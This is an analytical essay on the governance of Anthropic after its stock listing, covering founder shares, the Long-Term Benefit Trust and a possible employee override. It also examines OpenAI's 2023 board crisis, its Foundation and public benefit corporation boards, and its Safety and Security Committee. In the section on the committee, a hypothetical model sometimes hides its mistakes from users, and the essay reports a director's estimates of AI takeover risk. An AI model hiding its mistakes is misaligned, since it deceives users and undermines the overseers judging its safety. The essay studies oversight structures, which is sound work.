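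The founders can keep their power while owning little stock. A co-founder can give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. Two percent of 240 million shares is 4.8 million, worth about $430 million at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. If all seven founders kept only that minimum, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic also can't dilute the Class F vote by issuing new stock.

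If the members of Founder LLC cannot reach a majority, its 50.1% of the vote splits in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If the Class A holders split 60 to 40 in a contested election, the founders' votes would too, and the candidate the Class A holders preferred would win. The members cannot tie between two candidates if all seven vote. If one founder left, however, the remaining six could divide evenly, which would give public investors the deciding vote.

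### What happens as the founders leave

The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, it keeps its full 50.1% of the vote on general matters. If only three members remained, two of them could outvote every other stockholder on those matters, so power would be more concentrated than on the day of the listing.

After the share disappears, the Class A holders will have the whole general vote, but they will not be able to replace the board quickly. The directors will serve staggered three-year terms in three groups of similar size, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report on the Form S-1. Many companies once adopted this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, because a buyer who wins one election gains only some of the seats. Most large American companies now elect every director each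 year, which makes boards more responsive to stockholders.

If the Trust kept its four seats, public investors would elect a minority of the board, a few seats at a time. If the founders left, Anthropic would also lose the stockholders best placed to oppose the trustees.

Anthropic has also planned for the end of the Trust's stock. In its filing, the company described such provisions as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL. Even if somebody with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That purpose is weak protection by itself because it requires directors to balance several interests, and a director who wanted to release a risky model could usually argue that the balance favored it.

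### Three attempts to end the Trust's powers

Suppose the trustees have elected directors who intend to replace Dario Amodei, and another group wants to stop them by taking away the Trust's power over the board.

**Outside investors alone.** If every Class A holder other than the founders voted to curb the Trust, they would have about 43% of the general vote, including the votes of employees who own Class A shares. Amazon and Google would add no votes. The founders would defeat the proposal with the Class F share alone. If Founder LLC deadlocked, the Class F share would follow the investors' vote and they would win the general vote, but that vote doesn't elect or remove the Trust's directors. The activist investor from the 2024 debate would fail even after buying every share on the public market.

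The founders hold about 57% of the general vote, so they can win any ordinary stockholder vote on their own. To delete the Trust's rights from the charter, though, they would first need a board resolution, which the Trust's four directors could block. If one of those four seats were empty, as in the summer of 2026, the board could tie three to three, and under the pre-listing charter the chief executive normally broke such ties. Even if the board passed the resolution, the Trust could veto the amendment in a class vote because it is the only holder of Class T stock.

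Enlarging the board would not help the founders either, because the Form S-1 gives the Class T directors a majority of the authorized seats, however many there are. If the founders raised the number from seven to eleven, the Trust would be entitled to six. A merger would be more likely to work unless the charter requires the Trust's consent, but the board would still have to approve the merger.

Mowshowitz reads the Form S-1 as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the Trust. His reading is supported by the existence of Class E, a separate class of shares for employees that carries no claim on profits and a vote only on certain limited matters. Employees can already own Class A shares and vote them like anybody else, so there would be little reason to create Class E unless Anthropic wanted their approval, as employees, for a few unusual decisions. Overruling the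 Trust is an obvious candidate. Class E also excludes the co-founders, which makes sense if its purpose is to require a second consent that the founders cannot supply themselves.

Such an override can be lawful despite the Trust's veto over charter amendments. Delaware law allows a charter to make the rights of a class of shares depend on an outside event, including a decision by other people. Anthropic's charter could therefore provide that the Class T share loses its powers if the founders and employees vote for this by the required majorities. That vote would not amend the charter, so the Trust could not veto it. The trust agreement could also allow the two groups to dismiss the trustees, which would have much the same effect.

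Neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the cover page of the Form S-1 gives the share of Class E votes needed, so even if he is right about who would have to agree, we can't tell how hard it would be to get their agreement. If half of the Class E votes were enough, management would need to persuade only the more loyal half of the staff. If the threshold were 85%, as it was for one route in the old certificate, a dissenting sixth of the staff could protect the Trust. The distribution of votes also matters. One vote per employee would give power to the many recent hires, while votes based on seniority or stock awards would favor people who had worked with the founders for years.

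| Group | General vote after the listing | Could it have met the old certificate's thresholds? | Can it overrule the Trust now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside investors alone | About 43% at most | Only with 85% of all votes | No, because the founders can outvote them |
| Founders alone | About 57% | No, they also needed the preferred stockholders | Not by amending the charter, because the Trust has a veto |
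| Founders with employees | More than 57% | Only with 85% of all votes | Yes, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The old thresholds had to change with the listing because they depended on preferred stock, which normally converts into common stock when a company goes public. If Mowshowitz is right, the replacement changed both the percentages and whose consent the founders' route requires, from the investors who had financed the company to people who work for the founders.

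### Founder control as protection from the market

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. In other words, a company that may someday need to delay a profitable model should not need the approval of investors who bought its stock for the profits. The founders' share prevents ordinary stockholders from responding to such a delay by electing different directors to the three general seats, who could then press for the chief executive's removal.

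It also protects the Trust, because a hostile investor cannot force through an override that requires the founders' consent. In 2024, the main fear was that Amazon, Google or an activist investor would buy enough votes to dissolve the Trust. Since the listing, buying votes is not enough, because four of the founders would have to agree.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her Anthropic equity, which reduces the financial reward for putting profit first but doesn't remove it. The remaining 20% would be about 48 million shares, worth more than $4 billion per person at the November 20 price. The trustees, by contrast, own no equity.

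Companies with unequal voting rights have not generally been bad investments. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, since investors may have accepted unequal votes only from the most promising companies. The figures also cover only stockholders' returns, and Anthropic's overseers are supposed to protect people who own no stock. A company can enrich its investors while imposing serious risks on everybody else.

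The protection covers only pressure that comes through votes. When it listed, Anthropic had contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year, according to Zinner. Several of its suppliers also own its stock and have contractual rights that apply if, for example, Anthropic does not pay its rent. A founder who wanted to hold back a major model for a year could ignore stockholders' objections but would still have to make the payments due. The offering and the private sale raised about $117 billion after costs, which gives the company time, but it still depends on its customers.

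### Founder control as entrenchment

The case against the arrangement is that the founders run the company the Trust is meant to check. Insulating them from investors removes one of the few groups that could have challenged them, so the Trust has to do more of the checking. If the founders can also overrule the Trust with the employees' help, the only people who can overrule it are the ones it oversees.

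The trustees appoint new members by majority vote but must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice, according to the prospectus. Daniela Amodei, one of the company's leaders, sits on that committee, as Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allows. The notice would give management time to consult employees if the trustees planned to appoint a critic, though it does not give the committee a veto.

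Requiring the employees' consent is a real limit on the founders, who would have to explain publicly, or at least to thousands of people, why they wanted to disable the company's safety mechanism. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and some would know more about a dangerous model than any trustee. If the trustees had become incompetent or corrupt, employees would be well placed to notice, and they would be more credible judges of it than investors with money at stake in the next release.

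But the employees have reasons to side with the founders over the trustees. Management hires them, promotes them and decides their stock awards, and many of them stand to gain when the share price rises. They also know their executives personally, but may know the trustees only by name. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that an employee revolt helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI days after its board dismissed him in 2023. Those employees had no formal vote, whereas Anthropic's, if Mowshowitz is right, could back the founders with votes that have legal effect.

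An override can weaken the trustees even if nobody uses it. Suppose the trustees are considering new directors who would slow the company down, and they expect 70% of employees to side with Dario Amodei in a dispute. If the override requires a simple majority of Class E, the trustees may decide not to appoint them, and outsiders won't see that there was any disagreement. If it requires 85%, they can go ahead. The trustees therefore have more freedom when the founders are divided or a determined minority of employees is willing to support the Trust than when both groups back the chief executive.

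## OpenAI in November 2023: how a board with full legal power was replaced

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later, it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats, even though neither OpenAI's employees nor its investors had a formal vote on who oversaw the company.

### The nonprofit's bylaws

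The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., had a self-perpetuating board. Its January 2016 bylaws, which accompany OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's attorney general, made the directors its only members while they served on the board. Only the members could elect directors, remove them "with or without cause", set the board's size (up to seven) and amend the bylaws. A majority was enough for each.

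OpenAI may have changed some of the bylaws by 2023, but this rule seems to have remained in force. *Non-profit motives*, an article written within days of the dismissal, describes the same rule, under which a majority of directors could add or remove board members.

Investors had put their money into a for-profit subsidiary, not the nonprofit. Microsoft, the largest investor, had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. It could veto some decisions, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire. The 2019 partnership agreement required investors who had contributed a majority of the capital to approve mergers, dissolution and changes to the subsidiary's structure, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The filings do not list choosing directors or a chief executive among the decisions that needed this approval.

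Investors could not easily argue that the board had neglected their returns, either. The nonprofit's mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit for the subsidiary's investors and employees, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted.

### Four votes out of six

The board had six directors when it dismissed Altman.

| Director | Position | Signed the dismissal? | After the agreement |
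|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder, chief executive | No | Chief executive again, but off the board until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president, board chair | No | Back at the company, off the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist | Yes | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Left the board |
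| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Yes | Left the board |

The person who incorporated the nonprofit appointed its first directors. By August 2017, the directors were Altman, Elon Musk and Christopher Clark. The other five people in the table were not among them, so under the bylaws the directors at the time must have elected them. McCauley joined in November 2018.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the board was friendly to Altman, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony of October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Then several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons. Six remained, so Sutskever and the three independent directors had the four votes needed for a majority.

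Altman may have been close to controlling a majority of the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported her leaving. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing loyal directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the five remaining seats. But three votes out of six is not a majority, so they would have needed Toner to resign or another independent director to vote with them.

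The bylaws also helped the four directors act in secret. A special board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, which would have given Altman two days to win back a vote. But members could act without notice by majority written consent, so four members could remove Altman and Brockman as directors. They would then be the entire board, and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. This would explain how the four could sign a document ending Altman's employment on November 16, the day before he learned of it. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes that document.

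### From the dismissal to the agreement

On the night of Thursday, November 16, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. She called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of his firing at noon on Friday. The board's public statement (OpenAI, 2023) accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. It also said Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job. He and the head of research resigned within hours.

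By Saturday evening, Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella sent Altman the details about 32 hours after the dismissal. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Employees would not have to sacrifice a stake in OpenAI to support Altman.

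That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner denied this in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, writing that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. The talks ended quickly. Microsoft could probably have vetoed the deal anyway, since mergers needed its approval.

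Fortune (2023) reported on Sunday that Microsoft and the investment firms Thrive Capital and Tiger Global were working to bring Altman back and replace the board. According to another Fortune (2023) report, the directors agreed in principle to step down but did not, and were vetting possible successors themselves. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues.

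In a letter to the board on Monday, OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. According to a post reproduced by Search Engine Journal that day, 701 of 778 employees, or 90%, had signed. Field gives a later figure of more than 750, which would be at least 96% of the same workforce. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed, four days after he had signed Altman's dismissal.

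Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle", quoted in 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Coming Back and There's a New Board*. Altman would return as chief executive under a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo.

### Who chose the new directors

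Altman proposed those three names by text to Microsoft executives, who had spent the day commenting on candidates. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reports the exchange from an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, considered Summers too unpredictable, but Altman was willing to accept him.

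Neither Altman nor Microsoft could put anyone on the board, however. Altman had lost his seat, and with it his membership of the nonprofit. Under the bylaws, only Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could elect Taylor and Summers. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor named the new directors but did not describe the vote or resolution that made the change. The four could have elected the newcomers before three of them resigned, or the three could have resigned first and left D'Angelo, the sole remaining member, to elect them.

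The departing directors therefore had bargaining power until the end. Electing a new director took three of the four votes. Even if Sutskever and D'Angelo had both wanted a settlement, Toner and McCauley could have blocked it by refusing to vote for it or to resign.

The terms suggest that they used this power. Altman and Nadella had been discussing a board of five on Tuesday morning. The deal Altman accepted created a board of three, which excluded him and Brockman and kept one of the directors who had dismissed him. He also agreed to an investigation of the affair. He complained to Microsoft that the deal was "bullshit" while asking it to accept the terms. Nadella later testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board had the legal right to do so, but by then most of the staff were threatening to move to Microsoft.

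Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the new board. It also had some influence on who joined later. Nadella had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested had a background in safety, Nadella answered that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience had worried her, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

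### The 2024 review and the sworn testimony

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

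The first two findings are compatible, because a board that can dismiss a chief executive without cause does not have to show that it had no alternative. But the review was less independent than an outside inquiry would have been, because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board under the deal that restored Altman. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

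On the day it announced the findings, the board elected Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo as new directors and brought Altman back as a director. The board then had seven directors, the maximum under the 2016 bylaws. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

Testimony in the Musk case has since given more detail about the old board's reasons for removing Altman. Toner described a pattern of problems with his honesty, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). She learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them.

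This evidence makes the finding about safety look narrower. Even if the directors didn't think any particular product was dangerous, a board that can't rely on its chief executive's reports can't judge whether products are safe. Toner also thought OpenAI's procedures for decisions affecting its mission were inadequate.

Murati was one of Altman's most prominent public supporters that weekend, but according to the testimony, she had supplied most of the screenshots in the 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors. She testified that Altman had created chaos and said opposite things to different people, though she described her concerns as entirely about management. Toner complained that Murati never told her own staff how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision to remove Altman. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would win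 and didn't realize how much her own choice would affect the outcome.

### Did the rules fail, or did the directors?

One explanation is that the formal rules could not work because OpenAI's funders and staff were free to leave. The directors could have kept their seats indefinitely, but they might have been left with hardly any employees. Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology, and if it hired OpenAI's researchers, it could have continued much of the same work under an ordinary corporate board. Directors who cared only about the mission therefore had a reason to compromise, since that would at least keep the work under the nonprofit.

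Toner seems to have weighed this differently. According to Sutskever, when executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, she replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think the board was facing them.

The other explanation is that the rules worked and the directors used them badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him, and he didn't check her claims with the people involved, even though he had suggested talking to several of them. He expected employees not to feel strongly about the dismissal. The directors gave Murati less than a day to prepare, and Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation. Even Shear, whom the directors had chosen as chief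 executive, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Some witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice, but experts interviewed by Atkins (2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause.

The directors had a reason for some of this secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. The directors needed all four of their votes, and anyone else they consulted might have warned Altman. But this explains only why they kept quiet before the dismissal. Once they had removed Altman and Brockman from the board, they no longer needed to protect their majority, but they still did not give the staff examples of what Altman had done.

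A fuller explanation might have kept more employees on the board's side, particularly if Murati had supported it. If 40% of them had signed the letter instead of 90%, the board could have kept the company running while it looked for a permanent chief executive. The explanation would probably have had less effect on Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake and prepared its offer before the employees sent their letter. The directors' mistakes help explain why nearly all the staff revolted, but the revolt could force the directors out only because the staff had somewhere else to go, a threat that even a well-prepared board would have faced.

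Because the board chose its own members, replacing it was also simple once the directors were willing. Altman's supporters had to persuade four directors rather than win a stockholder vote or a lawsuit, and those directors could then appoint their successors with a few signatures.

OpenAI has since made it harder to dismiss its chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an analysis by one of Musk's expert witnesses. This rule would not have saved Altman in 2023, because all three nonemployee directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, voted to dismiss him. Their votes would have been enough without Sutskever's.

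## The OpenAI Foundation: who chooses its directors and the company's directors

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) gives the mission the two share as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

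In December 2024, OpenAI originally proposed that the company run itself while the nonprofit ran charitable programs in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they agreed not to object, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring. Most of the rules that now separate the Foundation from the company come from those concessions, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

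### Who elects the Foundation's directors

The Foundation's directors appear to elect one another. The 2016 bylaws, which OpenAI filed in California, required them to do so every year by majority vote. Directors whose terms had expired stayed until the board elected a successor, so a board that held no election would remain in office.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the current bylaws. The old bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, but the board had nine members at the time of the restructuring, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*, and eleven a year later. The directors must therefore have changed that limit, and they may have changed other provisions too. When the Foundation announced three new directors in 2026, it did not describe the vote or say how long they would serve.

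The California memorandum has detailed rules about the company's board but no rule on who elects the Foundation's directors. If the 2016 rule still applies, any six of the eleven Foundation directors can appoint anyone to the Foundation's board or remove any director from it. One of the eleven is Sam Altman, the chief executive they oversee. Unless he has to abstain, he can vote on every new overseer, whereas Dario Amodei can argue against a prospective trustee at Anthropic but has no vote on the appointment.

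### Who appoints and removes the company's directors

The Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors as long as the Foundation holds the company's Class N stock. It can also replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The company's stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's description of the certificate of incorporation. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three people on a board of nine, and the Foundation chooses the replacements.

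Removing a company director against the Foundation's wishes would be hard. After the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If all of that stock can vote on a removal and the Foundation votes no, removal requires about 90% of the other shares, which is impossible without Microsoft's support. New share sales could dilute the Foundation's stake and make removal easier, and investors can use even a failed vote to warn a director they consider too cautious.

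### The members of the two boards

The table shows both boards after the appointments of July and September 2026. It assumes that nobody has left the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) since OpenAI last listed its members.

| Director | Background | OpenAI Group board | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Member | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Member | No |
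| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Member | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Member | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Member | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Member | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Member | Yes |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Member | No |
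| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Member | No |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Non-voting observer | Yes |

All eleven are Foundation directors, and nine of them make up the company's entire board. Larry Summers, who joined in the 2023 settlement, was still a director at the restructuring but has since left.

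The OpenAI Foundation appointed Vélez and Vince to both boards at once. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their Wall Street experience with a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both also run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website, as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a later review of how OpenAI was keeping its promises.

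The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, or have any relationship that could compromise the director's judgment. Altman is the only manager on the board, so the board easily meets the employment requirement. But the board itself decides which outside relationships could compromise a director's judgment. The chief executive of a bank that uses OpenAI's software might be reluctant to vote to halt a product his own company relies on, even though a bank may have more reason than most to want safe software.

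### Why it matters that nine people sit on both boards

The Foundation's main power over the company is that it can dismiss the company's directors. Suppose the company's board voted nine to none for a contract that committed it to releasing new models faster than its safety staff could test them. The Foundation's board would then have to decide whether those nine directors had betrayed the mission, but the same nine people hold nine of its eleven seats. If the board decides by majority, the other two members, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of the nine to turn against their own decision.

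OpenAI briefly defends the overlap, saying it wants the mission and commercial success to "advance together" and wants to avoid "fragmented governance". Two boards with different members could give the company's managers conflicting instructions, or spend months arguing over which board had the right to make a decision. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders might also know little about the business. Helen Toner's complaint that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter shows how badly informed a nonprofit's directors can be.

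The need for information doesn't really justify the overlap, though. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any other material the board gets about AI safety and security. If that is enough for the person in charge of safety oversight, it should be enough for other Foundation directors. The remaining argument is that the overlap keeps the two boards' decisions consistent, but the power to remove directors is only useful when the boards disagree.

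Not For Private Gain argued that the power would matter a lot if the people holding it were loyal only to the mission. But if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, it said, the power is "effectively meaningless" as a way for the nonprofit to control the business, and would mainly protect the directors from large investors such as Microsoft. The campaign cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Elon Musk.

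That criticism is strongest when the nine agree with one another. When they are divided, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can decide the outcome. Under the company's 2025 bylaws, dismissing the chief executive takes two-thirds of its nonemployee directors. There are now eight of those, so it takes six votes, and three supporters are enough to save Altman's job. (David Schizer, the law professor behind the analysis that Shopifreaks reported, calculated in May that Altman needed only two directors besides himself. That figure seems to count Altman's own vote, which the rule as reported excludes.)

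If four of the eight want to dismiss Altman and four do not, the attempt fails on the company's board. But on the Foundation's board, those four could join with Kolter and Christiano to form a majority of six out of eleven and remove two of Altman's supporters from the company's board. That would leave six nonemployee directors, four of whom favor dismissal, which is exactly the required two-thirds. Without Kolter and Christiano, the four would lose on both boards. This assumes that the Foundation decides by simple majority and that the two-thirds rule counts only directors in office. The published documents don't confirm either assumption.

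### Training on two sets of duties

People who sit on both boards owe different duties on each. On the Foundation's board, they must act in support of the mission, for the benefit of the public. The company is a public benefit corporation, so on its board they must usually balance the mission against stockholders' returns. The same people could therefore properly make different decisions about the price of ChatGPT on each board.

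To address this, the California memorandum provides for annual training for everyone who serves on both boards. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers with expertise in corporate and nonprofit governance teach the sessions, which are supposed to ensure that directors understand their duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". It is a little odd for a company officer to teach directors when to overrule the company, although the outside lawyers may help. Not For Private Gain hoped the training would concentrate on handling divided loyalties, but doubted that even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep their two roles apart. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the sessions have taken place, but companies don't normally announce compliance training.

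Training can help a director who hasn't noticed a conflict, but it does much less for one who has noticed it and prefers the company's side. Separate lawyers for the Foundation's board would be a more useful precaution, because directors deciding whether to overrule the company would not depend on the company's counsel. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September 2026 to disclose whether the Foundation has separate lawyers.

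### The second director who serves only the Foundation

Two rules in the memorandum keep the boards from being identical. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. Within one year of the restructuring, "at least one current [nonprofit] director" besides the chair also had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

On the most natural reading of the rule, OpenAI met the deadline. On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC but would be only a non-voting observer at the company. He was still on the board in mid-November, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

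The word "current" leaves some doubt. OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there, which sounds like one of the 2025 directors giving up a seat on the company's board, and none of them did. But "current" could also refer to anyone who was a director at the end of the year, as Christiano was. Even Not For Private Gain had recommended a new, independent director with relevant expertise for the position. The Foundation said in general terms that Christiano's appointment was connected with its commitments to the attorneys general, but did not say that it fulfilled this one.

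Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He continues to advise the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or any evaluations of models.

Christiano is an unusually outspoken overseer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and warned that these numbers were rough. By November, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and wanted AI companies to stop some of their work on algorithms immediately. He has only one vote, but his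 statements make it hard to argue that the board picked him because he would stay quiet.

### Who sits on the Safety and Security Committee

The board created the SSC in May 2024 and chose its members (OpenAI, 2024). Taylor chaired it and Altman was a member. At that stage it could only make recommendations to the full board.

Altman left the committee in September 2024, seemingly because of concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024). Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The board defined the committee's authority in a written resolution dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

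Christiano's arrival brought the committee to five members, if the others have all stayed. Three of the five also sit on the company's board. The two who serve only the Foundation, Kolter and Christiano, are therefore a minority even on the committee most clearly meant to be independent of the company. If the committee decides by majority vote, the two need at least one of the other three to halt a release.

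They also depend on the full board for their places. The memorandum specifies which boards the chair may sit on, but it doesn't guarantee any individual a term. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve the company, and the Foundation's board could presumably replace Kolter as chair with Christiano or with a new Foundation director it elects. Changing the committee's members would be simpler than taking away its powers, since the Foundation has promised to warn California's attorney general of any material change to the committee's authority.

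### What the committee can stop

The SSC oversees how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions, but neither side has published the contract.

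Kolter interprets "safety and security" broadly. In an Associated Press interview carried by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, he said the committee looked beyond existential threats to the whole range of problems with widely used AI, including its misuse to design weapons and harm to chatbot users' mental health. It is less clear whether the committee could object to something like a military contract. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

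### Only the mission may count

OpenAI Group's directors usually balance the mission against stockholders' returns. On safety and security issues, the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, and not those returns "or any other interest". The same rule applies to the SSC's decisions.

If a new model would bring in $3 billion in its first three months, but testers found that it sometimes hid its mistakes from users, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the money, while directors of another public benefit corporation could weigh it against the harm. An OpenAI director who wrote in an email that the company could not afford to miss its quarterly target would be admitting to a breach.

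A careful director could also reach the same result by reasoning from the mission, which is to make AGI benefit humanity. The director could argue that an early release helps millions of people, that the revenue will pay for safety research, or that a less responsible competitor will otherwise get ahead. Such arguments may be sincere and even correct, but they also favor the profitable choice, so an outsider would find it difficult to tell whether the mission or the profit had persuaded the director. Not For Private Gain therefore proposed that the attorneys general require written records of the SSC's reasoning at the time of each important decision.

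The Foundation's own wealth makes this harder. The rule is meant to keep out the stockholders' interest in profit, but the Foundation is one of the largest stockholders. By September 2026 its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion, and it spends its money on causes such as curing diseases. It also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would bias the SSC toward speed. A Foundation director could tell himself that a higher share price serves the mission because it would fund more cures.

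### When the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the SSC had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. On many other occasions, its requests for more information before its final review had also delayed a release. He said the company had not pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real power, but he did not identify the models or explain what had worried the committee. Without those details, it is hard to tell why the company did not resist. It may respect the committee, or the delays may have been too short to matter much.

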